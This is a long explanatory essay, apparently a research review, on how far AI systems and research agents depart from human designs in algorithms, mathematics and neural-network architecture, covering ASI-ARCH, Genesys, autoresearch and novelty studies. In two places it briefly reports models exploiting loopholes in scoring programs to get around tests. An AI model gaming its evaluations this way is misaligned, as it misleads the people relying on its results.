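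The usual procedure finishes one dimension before starting the next. The new method runs the dimensions in parallel, so that the two-value steps in k dimensions happen together and form a Walsh transform, which replaces pairs of numbers with combinations such as their sum and difference along each axis of a k-dimensional cube. The remaining task is to compute a large batch of Walsh transforms slightly faster than one at a time. The method adds and subtracts partly finished transforms so that they exchange contents, which is possible only when both have reached the same stage. With just two transforms, bringing them to the same stage takes as much computation as the exchange saves, but with many dimensions and a very large batch there is a small saving.

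Most of these parts are named techniques from the last century, and Harvey stresses that the new algorithm builds directly on the one from 2021. Judged by its components, it is a known design with one crucial block replaced, though nobody had thought that replacement possible.

### From small improvements to the square root

Hundreds of problems of this sort had seen no progress for decades. Publishing the method started an unplanned experiment in which anyone with an AI coding tool could try to improve the exponent. The website Big O Speedrun keeps a public table of the best bounds, and an online project collected numbered improvements to the saving ε, all of which assume OpenAI's framework. The selection below comes mostly from the references in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026).

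| Number of the proposal | Saving in the exponent | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 4416 | 0.00268647 | |
| 4440 | 0.00296 | 0.00027 |
| 4441 | 0.00300105 | 0.00004 |
| 4470 | 0.00302015 | 0.00002 |
| 4568 | 0.00302016597 | 0.00000002 |
| 4707 | 0.0030201659769 | 0.000000000007 |

Small steps raised the saving from 2⁻¹⁸² to 0.003, a factor of about 10⁵². Some of these steps recombined earlier ones. For example, the contributor 1337isnot1337 applied one existing trick to the previous proposal's circuit in *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*. But the gains then shrank almost to nothing.

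Yao and Liu calculate where the ceiling lies for one of the best circuits. The circuit carries out a collection of jobs by means of smaller blocks, and the rank r of a job or block is the number of axes it acts on. The ranks of the jobs add up to 239,886 and those of the blocks to 239,134, which is 0.3 per cent less. A saving of c in the exponent is possible as long as

Σ r^(1−c) over the blocks < Σ r^(1−c) over the jobs.

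Raising c makes small ranks count for relatively more. The blocks are mostly smaller than the jobs, so their advantage shrinks and disappears at c ≈ 0.003020165977. Yao and Liu kept the circuit and sharpened the estimates to prove a saving of 0.0030201659 for the Fourier transform, a gain of 0.0000000059. This is tuning very close to an optimum that the same circuit cannot exceed.

In the same month OpenAI published a result that lowers the number of gates needed for the Fourier transform. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the result for linear circuits. Each gate in these circuits forms a weighted sum of two available values. The FFT uses on the order of N log N gates, but N(log N)^(1/2+δ) are enough for any δ above zero. Any such circuit needs at least a constant times N√(log N) gates, so the exponent of the logarithm cannot fall below 1/2.

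The faster circuit also uses the Walsh transform, but treats it as a product of many operators, each of which multiplies by plus or minus one. When many inputs are processed together with suitably shifted signs, a polynomial gives the exact result in almost every position, and its degree grows only as the square root of the number of operators. The circuit corrects the few remaining positions, which are known in advance, by interpolation. The square root probably arises for the same reason as in coin tossing, where the number of heads in k tosses is nearly always within a few multiples of √k of k/2. A polynomial that is correct in this narrow range is therefore correct almost everywhere.

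The proof that fewer gates cannot suffice uses a measure that combines a matrix's rank with its number of nonzero entries. A small circuit could be turned into a matrix that scores low on this measure, but the Fourier transform does not score low. Earlier proofs of such limits had to restrict the circuit, for example by forbidding large constants.

Even ignoring constant factors, the three savings would differ greatly on real inputs. The factor saved is (log₂ n)^ε. With ε = 2⁻¹⁸², it reaches 2 only when log₂ n is 2 to the power 2¹⁸², and with ε = 0.00302, when log₂ n is about 2³³¹. With ε = 1/2, it reaches 2 at n = 16 and would be about 4.5 for a million samples. The fast Fourier transform will stay in use in practice because the model doesn't count the work of moving data or preparing constants, which dominates the running time of real programs.

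This is the strongest evidence for a non-local jump in any of the cases so far. Thousands of small proposals had brought one family of circuits close to a calculable limit, and the better design is organised around a different principle. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because the limit applies to a particular circuit and a longer search through other circuits might have found better designs. The November paper also credits constructions by the online contributors, so the model had earlier work to build on.

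There is also no log from which to judge how the model reached its result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of the 372 October results came with their prompts and a summary of the attempts. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly one in eleven, and each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. That is far too little for a blind search through designs of this complexity. The model may still have moved from idea to idea in small steps, as a mathematician does on paper. If so, the steps were improvements in understanding, and the circuits written down along the way need not have been any faster.

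### The Jacobian counterexample and exact checking

A counterexample is a more compact kind of discovery. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps F from n complex numbers to n complex numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how F stretches space near each point, and if it is never zero, F can be undone near every point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes F everywhere. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

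Tao (2026) remarks in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. To verify a counterexample, one computes the Jacobian determinant, checks that it is constant, and checks that two different points have the same image. Three polynomials in three variables with degree at most 5 have 168 coefficients in total, so even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ maps to search. Changing one coefficient of a map with a constant determinant usually makes the determinant vary, so most single edits don't produce another candidate. Fable must have used some knowledge of which maps were promising, but we can't tell from the finished formula what it was.

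Exact checking helps such a search in two ways. It removes the lucky scores that misled so many architecture searches, so a program can try a huge number of candidates without collecting false winners. It also makes it safe to accept proposals far from known designs. An engineer would hesitate to adopt an unfamiliar network after one short training run, but a verified identity holds however it was found. For proofs, the programming language Lean provides this assurance by checking every logical step. About 42 per cent of the October results came with complete Lean proofs. The index *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats the warning in OpenAI's own files that some of the others could have problems, and OpenAI withdrew three within days.

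A checker verifies only the conditions people specify. Beck and colleagues had to add tests to their scoring programs because the language models had exploited loopholes in them. The formal statement of the November Fourier result is short enough for a specialist to compare with the paper. An independent programmer rebuilt the proof in about four hours, and when he changed the claimed exponent from one half to one third, the check correctly failed.

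Gideoni and colleagues tested the same kind of search without exact scores. They had programs design scaffolds, which are fixed sequences of language-model calls, to answer questions from a mathematics competition. They scored each scaffold on only three passes through the questions. The winning scaffolds were much less accurate on new questions than their scores had suggested, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

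## ASI-ARCH: language models designing attention layers

The searches for mathematical algorithms mostly had exact scores. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried a similar loop on neural networks, where scores are noisy and each trial takes hours of training. In their system, ASI-ARCH, language models proposed, programmed, tested and analysed 1,773 variants of an attention layer. The title refers to a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that human experts had not expected. Liu and colleagues claim a comparable advance, from automated optimization to automated innovation.

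### Linear attention and DeltaNet

Linear attention, which many hybrid language models use in most of their layers, stores earlier tokens in a matrix S of fixed size. Each token adds its value v to the matrix under its key k, and the query q reads the result:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, z_t = S_t q_t.

The layer only ever adds to this memory, so entries pile up. If the layer stores 3 and later 5 under the same key, it reads back 8. DeltaNet, which Songlin Yang and other researchers made practical for large models in 2024, looks up what the memory already returns for a key and corrects only the difference:

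S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ.

The number β_t sets the strength of the correction. With β_t = 1 and a key of length one, the layer in the example reads back 5. Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, also lets old entries fade. Mamba2 is another human-designed layer with a fixed-size memory.

### The ASI-ARCH loop

ASI-ARCH starts from DeltaNet and keeps a pool of the 50 best designs so far. For each new design, it picks a parent at random from the top ten and shows a language model the parent's code, with four other designs from the pool as examples. The model writes a short motivation for a change and then the code.

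The system then checks whether the proposal is novel. It finds the five earlier proposals with the most similar motivations, and a language model decides whether the new one is different enough. This prevents repetition within the search, but an idea published years ago can pass. The system also checks for code that is too slow on long texts or lets a token use information from later tokens.

The system then trains a network of about 20 million weights on a billion tokens and tests it on 500 questions from each benchmark. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and fixes the code. Another language model then analyses the results, compares the design with its parent and siblings, and describes the design's weaknesses. The system uses this description to search a store of ideas from nearly 100 papers on linear attention, and the best matches inform later proposals.

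Designs compete on the following score:

Fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + J], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The two Δ terms measure improvement over DeltaNet, and σ squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1. A design that only equals DeltaNet gets about 0.5 on each. J is a language model's score for the design, based on criteria including novelty, complexity and correctness. Raising that score from 5 to 8 out of 10 adds about 0.1 to the total, as much as raising one of the measured terms from 0.5 to 0.8.

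The judge's instructions rated DeltaNet 5 and Gated DeltaNet, which is DeltaNet with a gate added, a perfect 10. This may have steered the search towards gates. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, explains that σ compresses the measured differences late in the search, so the judge's opinion then counts for relatively more.

### From 1,773 designs to five

Of the 1,773 small networks, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both training loss and benchmarks, so the filter passed about three quarters of candidates and wasn't very selective. It was also noisy, because an average over seven tests of 500 questions each has a standard error of about 0.8 points, more than the 0.37-point difference between DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet.

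Liu and colleagues removed designs that were too large or complex and retrained about 400 at roughly 340 million weights. They called 106 of these state of the art. A later revision of the paper gives about 150 retrained designs and 105 state-of-the-art ones, and *ASI-Evolve* also counts 105. Scores at the small size were poor predictors of the ranking at the larger size. HyenaMAFR, the best of the published designs at 20 million weights, scored 43.4 at the larger size, which was about average for the group. The best design at the larger size scored 44.6 there but only 37.0 as a small network, where HyenaMAFR had scored 40.7.

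Five designs went on to longer training. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent, over eight tests at the smaller model size and 14 at the larger. The results at the larger size come from Xu and colleagues, who trained each model on 100 billion tokens.

| Design | Main addition to DeltaNet | 340 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | | 46.54 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Fading memory | 47.32 | 50.46 |
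| Mamba2 | (separate design) | 47.84 | 51.38 |
| PathGateFusionNet | Two-stage router | 48.51 | 51.48 |
| ContentSharpRouter | Router with adjustable sharpness | 48.34 | 51.61 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | Independent gates | 48.29 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | Router with guaranteed minimum shares | 48.24 | 51.79 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | Separate control for every token | 48.18 | 51.11 |

All five beat the three human designs at the smaller size. At the larger size, four did, and the fifth scored below Mamba2. FusionGatedFIRNet led DeltaNet by 0.97 points and Mamba2 by 0.63. Xu and colleagues describe the 0.97-point lead as nearly three times the human gain, meaning Mamba2's 0.34-point lead over DeltaNet.

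### Gates, routers and short convolutions

The five designs have much in common. Each runs several branches side by side, typically DeltaNet's memory, a short convolution over the last few tokens, a longer convolution and a direct copy of the input. The output is a weighted sum,

y_t = Σ_i g_i(x_t) · b_i(x_t),

where b_i is the output of branch i and g_i is a weight that depends on the current token. In most of the designs a router sets the weights with a softmax, so a branch can gain only at the expense of the others. FusionGatedFIRNet uses a separate gate between 0 and 1 for each branch, so it can turn several fully on at once. The remaining differences mostly concern how to stop the router from neglecting a branch.

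These parts all have human precedents. Liu and colleagues compare one of the designs to a mixture of experts, an established type of network in which a router divides the work among several subnetworks. The parallel convolutions also resemble the Evolved Transformer. The designs therefore recombine existing parts, with some tuning of the gates.

The five designs were probably also reachable in small steps. ASI-ARCH made every design by editing the code of an earlier one, and the published family tree leads back to DeltaNet. A router that gives nearly all its weight to the memory branch behaves almost like plain DeltaNet, so a search can add one branch at a time without passing through a much worse design. None of the five designs seems to require rewriting a whole layer in one edit, though a language model can do that.

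The same preference appears across the whole search. A language model extracted about 5,000 components from the written motivations, and people sorted them into 40 categories. Gates and convolutions were the most common. Physics-inspired mechanisms were rare, even though the model proposing designs was instructed to look to thermodynamics, topology or cellular automata for something fundamentally different whenever a proposal repeated earlier ones. The best designs drew on a narrower range of components than the rest.

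### Where the ideas came from

Liu and colleagues also asked a language model whether each component most likely came from the stored papers, from analysis of earlier experiments, or from the designing model's own ideas.

| Designs | Papers (%) | Earlier experiments (%) | Original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51.7 | 38.2 | 10.1 |
| Best designs | 48.6 | 44.8 | 6.6 |
| All others | 51.9 | 37.7 | 10.4 |

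Liu and colleagues emphasise the middle column. They conclude that an AI system cannot reach breakthroughs by reusing past successes, and must explore and learn from its own results, as human scientists do. They also reasonably regard the winners' reliance on a few proven techniques as normal scientific practice.

The last column suggests that originality did not help on average and may have hurt, since original ideas were about a third less common among the best designs than among the others. Papers remained the largest source of ideas even for the best designs. The experiments aren't an independent source, because the designs they tested had come largely from the papers.

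The rise in the middle column may partly reflect timing. Designs from late in the search had more experiments to draw on and better parents, so they would probably have scored higher and cited more experience even if the analysis had contributed nothing. The labels are also uncertain, because the judge could count an idea as original when the designing model had reproduced it from a paper outside the stored hundred, or credit a paper for an idea that only resembles it. The figures are better evidence of a general reliance on known ideas than of the exact share of original ones.

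### Luck, size and running speed

A lead of 0.97 points could be partly luck. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates comparisons of architectures with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the same scale as the test by Xu and colleagues. The full version of that work, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), trained models with eight random seeds and found that benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when only the starting weights changed. Both Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues give a single score for each design, with no estimate of how much it would vary between training runs. The revised ASI-ARCH paper includes two reruns of the search, but these don't show whether a particular design would keep its lead if trained again.

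The results show signs of such noise. Gated DeltaNet was 0.78 points ahead of DeltaNet at the smaller size but 0.58 behind at the larger. Most of the deficit at the larger size comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which Gated DeltaNet scored 54.0 per cent and DeltaNet 60.6. BoolQ also accounts for more than half of PathGateFusionNet's lead over DeltaNet at the smaller size. PathGateFusionNet was the best of the five at that size but only fourth at the larger.

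The case for FusionGatedFIRNet is stronger because its lead over DeltaNet is spread across many tests. Perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, were relatively stable in the seed experiments. FusionGatedFIRNet reached a perplexity of 15.8, compared with 17.0 for DeltaNet and 16.7 for Mamba2. On HellaSwag it scored 58.5 per cent, against 56.3 for DeltaNet and 58.6 for Mamba2. It is therefore probably a real improvement on DeltaNet, but its advantage over Mamba2 is less clear.

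Some of the improvement may come from size. Liu and colleagues report that most of the search's designs have 400 to 600 million weights, presumably at the larger of their two scales, where DeltaNet has about 340 million. They filtered out the most excessive cases, but extra branches and routers still add weights and arithmetic. A fairer comparison would enlarge DeltaNet to match each new design in weights and training time.

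The original paper does not compare speed or memory use, because nobody had written optimized GPU code for the new layers. Xu and colleagues concede that even with such code, the designs may not run as fast as the best human-engineered layers. The search did stop training runs that took two or three times as long as others, but designs considerably slower than DeltaNet could still pass. Speed matters here because linear attention exists mainly to save time and memory. The Evolved Transformer lost much of its apparent advantage once its speed was taken into account.

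Canon layers, a human design introduced by Allen-Zhu, add a weighted sum of neighbouring tokens to a network, much like a short convolution. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a follow-up with models of up to 8 billion weights, found that a simple gated linear attention with Canon layers matched Gated DeltaNet and beat Mamba2. Better mixing of neighbouring tokens can therefore matter more than the type of memory. A useful test would be to give DeltaNet the extra convolutions without the routers and measure how much of ASI-ARCH's gain remains.

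### Optimization or innovation

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier architecture searches could only choose from building blocks fixed by people, whereas ASI-ARCH can write any code. Its search space is much wider than NASNet's list of 13 operations. But people still chose DeltaNet as the starting design, selected the papers it drew on, and required each design to keep the same interface, process text in chunks and remain efficient on long texts. The search changed one layer of a standard language model and could not reorganise the rest.

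The paper also claims the first scaling law for scientific discovery, because the cumulative number of state-of-the-art designs rose linearly with computing time. Any process with a steady success rate produces such a line, including random draws judged against a fixed pass mark. In this search, about one in 17 attempts passed. The average score of the best 50 designs also rose throughout the search, but the average of the best 50 random draws would rise too as more were drawn.

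To show that the loop learns, the researchers would need a control. One option is to make random changes to DeltaNet and give the resulting variants the same training and selection. Another is to ask the language model for 1,773 independent variants of DeltaNet without showing it any results, which is closer to the baselines Gideoni and colleagues used for code evolution. Liu and colleagues report neither control, and say the cost prevented them from testing the parts of their system separately. Xu and colleagues did test the parts, but on circle packing, where a trial takes little compute and the score is exact. Choosing parents at random worked well early on but fell behind later.

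No one seems to have independently replicated the five designs. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a newer system for the same kind of problem, with budgets matched by the number of arithmetic operations. The paper warns that the system's reviews and checks do not guarantee that a design is correct or new.

The group now describes its work somewhat more modestly. In July 2025 Liu and colleagues announced "genuine scientific superintelligence" in architecture design. In a later paper, Xu and colleagues ask whether AI can speed up its own development and offer "early evidence" that it can, though they still say the designs significantly outperform those of human experts.

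### Genesys

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes a similar system, Genesys, with a more informative control. Genesys started from five human designs, including a GPT-style transformer and Mamba2, and could consult a library of 297 papers. Its language models replaced parts of a design or combined parts of two designs, and wrote a whole block from scratch in about 5 per cent of cases. Genesys trained 1,062 designs at 14 million weights, then trained fewer and fewer of them at larger sizes, up to 350 million.

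At the largest size, the best new design averaged 61.81 per cent over nine tests and the transformer 61.78, which is effectively a tie. The other four finalists scored lower than the transformer. The paper reports that its new designs had the best result on six of the nine tests, but those wins are spread over five designs.

As a control, Cheng and colleagues ran the search without experimental results, so it chose parents at random. Average fitness rose by 2.2 points over the first 300 designs, compared with 4.1 for the full system. After 500 designs, the gains were 1.7 and 5.9 points. Removing access to the papers mattered less, with a gain of 3.4 points over the first 300 designs. When the system had to start every proposal from one of the five human designs, with no access to its own earlier work, average fitness did not improve over time. Selection by score therefore helped Genesys,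 and its progress came from accumulating changes over many generations. The language model still wrote the changes in every version, so the experiment does not show how random edits would have done.

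## How far AI research agents depart from human designs

ASI-ARCH and Genesys surround their language models with fixed components, such as pools of parent designs and fitness formulas. An AI research agent has far fewer of these. It is a language model that can edit files, run programs, read the results and choose the next experiment. It can rewrite any line of code, so it could in principle replace a whole design in one edit. Several studies from 2026 measured how far such agents actually move from human designs.

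### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, introduced a widely discussed agent of this kind, autoresearch, in March 2026. It works on 630 lines of Python code that define and train a small language model, and it repeats a simple loop:

1. Read the current code and the results of earlier experiments.
2. Make one change to the code.
3. Train the model for five minutes.
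4. Keep the change if the score improves, and otherwise restore the old code.

The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 per cent. Some critics replied that Karpathy had merely rediscovered automated machine learning, the field that includes architecture search. Karpathy called the older architecture searches "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet.

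The agent's possible edits are far less restricted than in those searches, but it selects them by hill climbing. It discards a redesign with ten interdependent parts unless the redesign improves the model within five minutes of training. The 20 improvements also look like separate small steps, since each helped when the agent added it and all of them carried over to a bigger model.

### Tuning or redesign

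In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the freedom to rewrite code helps. They gave autoresearch and several standard optimizers the same task of improving a language model with about 50 million weights. Every method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU and ran three times. The standard optimizers could change only 14 settings, which a program had extracted from Karpathy's script. Most of these are numbers such as learning rates, but they also include the network's depth and its pattern of long and short attention windows.

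One of the optimizers, TPE, dates from 2011. It tracks which settings have scored well and which have scored badly, and tries new ones that resemble the good ones. Another, CMA-ES, draws settings from a bell curve and moves, stretches or narrows the curve as results come in. Ferreira and colleagues also built a hybrid in which CMA-ES makes every proposal, but in 30 per cent of trials a language model is given the optimizer's statistics and may replace the proposal with its own.

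| Method | What it could change | Best bits per byte | Spread between runs | Trials that ran out of memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting script | | about 0.991 | | |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16 |
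| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11 |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17 |

TPE and the agent with Opus 4.6 performed about equally well, since their results differed by 0.0002, about a tenth of the usual variation between runs. Both clearly beat random search, which wasted more than half its trials on settings that did not fit in the GPU's memory. Letting the agent rewrite the whole program therefore brought no measurable gain over tuning 14 settings with TPE.

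The test may have held the agent back. Ferreira and colleagues gave it no tools and no access to research papers, and they told it to prefer a small gain from deleting code to a large gain from added complexity, which discourages ambitious redesigns. They also compared scores without classifying the edits, so the agent may have redesigned parts of the network without improving its score.

The hybrid's success seems to come from ordinary engineering knowledge. In one trial the language model replaced long attention windows with short ones, which need less memory, and rounded the batch sizes to powers of two, which suit GPUs. A model with only 0.8 billion weights, handling a tenth of the trials, did almost as well as Opus, averaging 0.9744 over two runs. When a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, handled 80 per cent of the trials, the average worsened to 0.9902, little better than the starting script.

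Wijaya separated tuning from redesign more directly, in 3,106 training runs with an autoresearch agent based on GPT-5.4. The agent worked on a model with 8.6 million weights and made about 100 changes in each search. One version could change anything, and another could change only the training settings. If B is the best score in bits per byte, then

gain from tuning = B(starting design) − B(tuning only),

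gain from architecture = B(tuning only) − B(full agent).

On English text the three scores were 1.153, 1.147 and 1.123, so architecture accounted for 81 per cent of the total gain. On strings that encode the structure of drug-like molecules, tuning alone did better, with 0.581 against 0.586 for the full agent. Wijaya argues that the starting architecture was already good enough for such simple data, so changing it used up trials that tuning could have used better. The results for proteins were inconclusive.

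The agent did redesign the network on English, but mostly with known components. The most useful changes included gated feed-forward networks and a form of attention in which all the heads (parallel copies of the attention step) share one set of keys and values. Random search chose the depth, width, number of heads, activation and attention window at random and left the training settings alone. It did not differ significantly from the agent in how quickly it improved the score on English, but with only three to five searches per method, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

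Wijaya's agent arrived at different architectures for English, proteins and molecules, but all 41 of its useful changes also worked on the other kinds of data, with a loss of less than 1 per cent. Wijaya concludes that the differences mostly reflect the order in which the agent happened to try things, rather than what each kind of data needs. This is plausible, although the 1 per cent threshold is lenient, because on the molecule strings a loss just below it would cancel more than half of the agent's total gain.

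Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, makes the strongest claim for redesign. Two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments in 27 days on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. Li grouped the designs by their two main components and calculated

η² = variation in scores between groups / total variation in scores.

The choice of components explained 94 per cent of the variation, and other factors, mainly training settings, explained the remaining 6 per cent.

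This figure comes from only 838 of the experiments, because most of the others had incomplete records or ran before people fixed four bugs in the system. When Li took ten experiments from each group, so that the large groups did not dominate, η² fell to 0.50. The main choice was also among six backbones, large networks that other researchers had already trained to extract features from images or video. Among designs with the winning backbone, V-JEPA 2, the choice of the second component explained just 3.5 per cent of the variation.

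A choice can matter enough to have a high η² without being a redesign. Switching from a still-image backbone to a video backbone can change the score a great deal, yet it takes one line in a settings file. Thirteen random draws from a list of six backbones include any given one about 91 per cent of the time, and the top designs in Li's random search also used V-JEPA 2. However, that list already contained V-JEPA 2, so the random search doesn't show how hard it was to think of using it. The agents tried only still-image backbones during the first ten days.

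After 50 experiments, the agents' best design had an average precision of 0.985 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.965 for random search. But Li started counting after the last bug fix, when the agents could already draw on thousands of earlier experiments, so the comparison favours them. The paper's headline score of 0.9245 is on a different scale, so it can't be compared with these two. The agents went beyond the original list of designs at least once, by joining the outputs of three backbones, and the best of these combinations ranked tenth.

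The three studies separate tuning from architecture differently. The network's depth is one of Ferreira and colleagues' 14 settings but is part of the architecture in Wijaya's experiment, and for Li an architecture is mostly a choice of pretrained model. The studies' percentages are therefore not comparable, and none of them measures how much a design differs from what people had already built.

### Counting the modules that differ

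Yang and colleagues measured that distance. They chose six tasks, including classifying photographs of birds, recognising emotions in text and forecasting time series, and collected 327 human methods for them. For each task, language models and human experts divided the methods into modules and listed the options that people had used for each module. The distance of an agent's design a from the set H of human methods is the number of modules in which it differs from its closest relative:

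d(a, H) = min over h in H of Σ_v [x_v(a) ≠ x_v(h)].

Here x_v(a) is the option that design a uses in module v, and the bracket is 1 if the two options differ and 0 if they match. The following invented example has four modules.

| Design | Backbone | Cropping | Training objective | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human method 1 | Transformer | None | Standard | One model |
| Human method 2 | Convolutional | Around the bird | Contrastive | Several models |
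| Agent's design | Transformer | None | Contrastive | Several models |

The agent's design differs from method 1 in the last two modules and from method 2 in the first two, so its distance is 2. Every option in it comes from a human method, which makes it a recombination.

Six agents, built on models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, worked on each task both with and without a folder of relevant papers and code. In each run, they had up to 24 hours on one GPU and could submit up to ten designs. Of all the submitted designs, 45.3 per cent matched a human method in every module, and 73.7 per cent differed from the nearest human method in at most one module. Only 3.2 per cent, or 23 designs, did not fit into the human design space.

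None of those 23 designs ranked in the top quarter for its task. If unusual designs were as good as the rest, we would expect about six to rank there, and the chance of none doing so would be roughly one in 750. The evidence is weaker than that, because designs from the same run tend to resemble each other and so are not independent draws. Still, it matches the pattern in ASI-ARCH, where original ideas were less common among the best designs than among the others.

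The agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 combinations of agent, task and folder, eight of them on the emotion task. In all ten, the best design combined the predictions of several models, a standard way to improve accuracy. On a weather-forecasting task, however, the best design differed from every human method in at least three modules and reduced the error from the human record of 0.217 to 0.207. Larger departures from human designs can therefore succeed, though they rarely did.

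How far an agent departs from human designs seems to depend on the program around the language model as well as on the model itself. Codex and MLEvolve both used GPT-5.5, but at least 68 per cent of Codex's designs were within one module of a human method, while only 16 per cent of MLEvolve's were, and 57 per cent of MLEvolve's differed in three or more modules. MLEvolve also had the worst average ranking of the six agents, so there is no sign that its wider exploration was well directed.

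Few of the matches can have come from agents looking up the answer during the experiment. Agents with access to the internet searched for existing methods in only 2 of 60 cases, and those with a folder of papers opened about 5 per cent of its contents. The folder improved the score in 20 comparisons and lowered it in 15. The agents probably relied on what their language models had learned in training about earlier research.

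The measure can miss large jumps because it counts the modules that differ without weighing their importance. A design with a completely new component in one module has a distance of 1, the same as a design that swaps one familiar training objective for another. Even the transformer might have scored low, since most of its parts were old. Such cases cannot have been common among the agents' designs, because 95.3 per cent of the options they used within the human design spaces had already appeared in a human method.

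### Reviews of novelty

Whether a solution contains a new component is an imperfect guide to its novelty, because a new component can be trivial and a new combination can contain a clever idea. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, therefore looked for novelty directly. The group, mostly at the Chinese company Meituan, gave seven models 36 research and engineering tasks, three times each, with between 2 and 12 hours per attempt. They reviewed the best of the three solutions for every model and task, 252 in all. Claude Opus 4.8 read the code changes and the agent's notes and assigned each solution to one of eight categories. People checked every solution it labelled novel, and kept the label only if the central idea clearly went beyond established approaches to the task.

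Three of the 252 solutions passed. The largest group, 44 per cent, added several known techniques to a standard approach. Another 16 exploited a loophole in the scoring, so solutions that departed from standard practice more often got around the test than introduced a new idea.

The three novel solutions also used familiar parts. GLM-5.2 built a circuit for comparing numbers that needs no spare bits. Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating motion and shifting the pixels to match. LongCat-2.0 identified a small set of bits in a network's normalization layers as a bottleneck. Li and colleagues attribute the novelty to insights about the particular tasks, since none of the three solutions introduced a new basic technique. None came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which had the best overall scores, but three cases are too few to show whether stronger models are more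 or less inventive.

The count of three is probably somewhat low, because people checked only the solutions that the language model had called novel, and any new idea it failed to recognise was not counted. The agents also had little reason to invent anything. Each task started from a deliberately weak program and scored the result against an expert's solution, so an agent could do well by applying standard improvements. Only seven of the 36 tasks were about developing models.

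Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found much the same for computer hardware. In *ArchEval*, they asked four agents to design parts of computers, such as processors and memory systems, and tested the designs in simulators. In the six challenges that required new code, a language model judged one of 72 submissions to be novel. It was a rule by GPT-5.5 for deciding which data to remove when a processor's cache, its small fast memory, is full. The standard rule removes whatever has gone unused the longest, while the new one picks almost at random, with some adjustments. It performed only 0.91 times as well as the standard rule. Random removal is also an old idea, so the rule's novelty is debatable.

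### Why the agents stay close to known designs

One reason is the keep-or-discard rule. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a single agent's work over about ten weeks and 100 experiments. People gave the agent an unusual image network in which attention compares channels (the different features the network extracts) instead of positions in the image. They chose this problem because most published recipes would not fit it.

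On CIFAR-10 the agent raised accuracy from 69.7 to 96.6 per cent, and its first change accounted for 79.5 per cent of that gain. That change added a feed-forward network after each attention step, a standard part of transformers that the starting design lacked. The whole model also grew along the way, from 1.7 to 5.8 million weights.

Progress then slowed. Most of the next dozen experiments still helped, but in the 29 after those the agent mainly adjusted settings, and only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points. At that point people gave it access to research papers, told it to base its ideas on them, and explicitly allowed it to change the code. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5 to 76 per cent, although the language model stayed the same. The gains per successful experiment did not grow, but the agent got past the earlier plateau. Because several things changed at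 once, nobody can say how much the papers themselves contributed.

In the final phase, on ImageNet, the agent found a small improvement by adapting a published method for simplifying attention. It then tried five variations on the same method, all of which failed. In its notes from this period, it repeatedly called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but each time it proposed another variation. After a bold experiment failed, it usually made several cautious ones, even when its instructions permitted another bold attempt. The bolder ideas of this phase came partly from people, who had listed five example directions, and the agent eventually tried a version of each.

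Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the rules they imposed. The agent had to work from a single current design, test one change at a time and discard any change that did not help immediately. It therefore could not combine two changes that fail separately but would work together, which is what a non-local jump requires. They attribute a smaller part to the language model, mainly its caution after failures and its preference for well-known papers. This division is their judgement about one run with one agent, and they did not test the agent under different rules.

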